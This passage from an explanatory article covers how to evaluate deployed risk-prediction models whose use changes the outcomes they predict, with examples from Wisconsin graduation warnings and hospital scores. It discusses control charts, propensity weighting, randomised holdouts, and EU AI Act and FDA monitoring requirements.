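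The system did rank students well. About 97% of those rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those rated moderate and fewer than 70% of those rated high. But the researchers doubt that the system needed data on individual students. When they used only school and district information to select the riskiest 11% of students, 68% of that group graduated, compared with 61% of a group selected using individual data as well. Even if the ratings helped students, a simpler way of choosing whom to help might have worked as well.

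A comparison at a cutoff identifies the effect only for people close to it, and it measures the effect of the rating, not of the whole system. Wisconsin schools could see the scores as well as the ratings, so a counsellor might have treated students at 75.4% and 75.6% alike while giving both more help than they would otherwise have received. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) dates the system to 2012–2023 and reports that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores.

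The design fails if another programme uses the same cutoff or if people can choose their side of it, as Colombian households and officials did with the poverty score.

### The same cases every month

An evaluator with no comparison group can still check whether the model has changed by running the deployed system each month on a fixed set of cases with known outcomes. Nobody acts on these results. If the answers change, the software, its settings or the data pipeline must have changed. If the answers stay the same while performance on new cases falls, the cause is in the new cases or in how their outcomes arise and are recorded.

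A university that pays for an AI-text detector could keep a panel of essays from before 2022 and rerun the detector on it regularly, since the vendor may update the detector without notice. But the panel can't show whether the classifier has changed the population. The veterans' hospitalization score had fixed coefficients, so it would have produced the same results on a panel every year, whether or not case management had kept patients out of hospital. Panels also become less representative as the population changes, and they can't be used to measure accuracy if developers train on them.

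A hospital can also run a new model on current patients before launch without showing doctors its predictions. Doctors then cannot act on the predictions, so the outcomes are a fair test of the model's accuracy unless doctors are already acting on an older tool.

### Monitoring while doctors act on the score

Often, every doctor sees the score and the evaluator has only the resulting records. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) adapt the control chart, a method from factory quality control, to this situation in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*. Their chart follows only patients who received no extra treatment.

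In the simplest form of the test, the evaluator adds up the differences between outcomes and predicted risks as new patients arrive. Suppose 100 untreated patients each have a predicted risk of 20%. About 20 should have the event, with a standard deviation of 4. If 32 do, the running total is 12, or three standard deviations. Nobody knows when a decline might begin, so the evaluator calculates the total from every possible starting date and uses the largest. Checking so many totals raises the risk of a false alarm, so the evaluator simulates outcomes as if calibration had not changed and sets the alarm limit high enough to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at, say, 10%.

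As described earlier, the method requires untreated patients either to resemble treated patients with the same predicted risk or to differ from them by an amount that stays constant. If doctors also consider age, the evaluator can compare patients with the same predicted risk and age. But the evaluator cannot adjust for things that doctors notice and do not record.

Even when the first condition held, doctors' greater trust in the model delayed the alarm in simulations where calibration worsened most for high-risk patients, because doctors left fewer of those patients untreated.

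The researchers' test on the surgical nausea model, described earlier, used records of 2,434 patients in San Francisco. Monitoring began in mid-December 2019, and the chart raised an alarm in late 2020. By then, the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health. Any of these could have caused the alarm. A control chart can show that calibration has changed and roughly when, but not why.

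Another approach, propensity weighting, gives more weight to untreated patients of a kind that doctors usually treat. In this invented example, the hospital's tool has flagged 100 patients, and doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the moderate ones.

| Flagged patients | Severe | Moderate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Untreated | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Untreated who deteriorate | 8 | 8 | 16 (32%) |
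| Weight per untreated patient | 5 | 1.25 | – |
| Weighted number who deteriorate | 40 | 10 | 50 of 100 (50%) |

The weight is one divided by the chance of staying untreated. Weighting raises the estimated precision from 32% to 50%, the precision the model would have had if nobody had received extra treatment. Weighting works only if every kind of patient has some chance of staying untreated and the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. The first condition is more likely to fail when a model is accurate and doctors follow it closely.

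Randomising treatment would satisfy both conditions, but it does not always speed up detection. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, simulated a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions, with a follow-up appointment as the treatment. Randomising led to faster alarms when the model had got worse for patients with an appointment, but slower alarms when it had got worse for patients without one. Doctors left most patients without an appointment, so randomising reduced the data on that group. The fastest valid method overall checked whether predicted risks had become too extreme in particular groups of patients, rather than tracking precision.

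### The case against withholding a prediction

Withholding a score may harm the patient whose doctor does not see it. As Chislett and colleagues point out, doctors have a duty to use information that could help their patients. A random holdout benefits future patients while putting current ones at risk, usually without their consent. Patients who agreed to take part would be an unrepresentative group, and their consent would not justify exposing them to serious harm. Holding out whole regions would avoid treating patients at the same hospital differently, but people's care would then depend on where they live.

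Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that not using a holdout can be less ethical than using one. Without a holdout, retraining can make the score inaccurate for everyone, whereas a holdout limits the harm to the people in it. Held-out patients can still receive every treatment, but their doctors must judge without the score, as they did before it existed. This argument is stronger for tooth decay than for sepsis, where a missed warning can be fatal.

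The objection to withholding scores also assumes that the scores help, though perhaps nobody has shown that they do. After about a decade of early warnings in Wisconsin, researchers still could not say whether the warnings had raised graduation rates. If the state had withheld some students' ratings at random in the first years, it might have found out, without denying those students anything known to help them.

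Evaluators can reduce the burden on individuals by keeping the holdout small, or by rotating it so that nobody goes without the score for long. Rotation works badly if the score's effects last, because a patient who was flagged last year may still be receiving extra care after moving into the holdout.

They can also randomise only near the threshold, where it is least clear whether a patient needs help. If the hospital flags patients with a predicted risk above 30%, it could show or hide the flag at random for those between 25% and 35%, and always show it above 35%. Suppose 50 patients a month fall in this range and flagging lowers their risk from 30% to 20%. The hospital would need about 590 patients, or about a year's worth, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Unlike the Wisconsin comparison, this trial would not depend on fitting lines to the data, but it still would not measure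 the flag's effect on the patients at greatest risk.

### What regulators require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses feedback loops only in high-risk systems that continue to learn after their release. It requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The provision doesn't cover a model that stays fixed, even if acting on its predictions changes the outcomes used to judge it.

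Article 72 is broader and requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, including data from the organisations that use it. Those organisations must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum would be too short for a score like SPARRA, which predicts admissions over a year, because an evaluator could not match the earliest predictions with a full year of outcomes.

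These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, education and hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices that use AI. In 2021, it and the Canadian and British regulators published principles that include monitoring deployed models and managing the risks of retraining. Manufacturers can also ask the FDA to authorise a plan for future updates, so that they do not need a new authorisation for each one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that biases from retraining could go undetected if developers can update models without new approval.

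In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in real-world use, including how to detect and respond to changes over time. The request creates no obligations. Neither the AI Act's monitoring article nor the 2021 principles require a comparison group.
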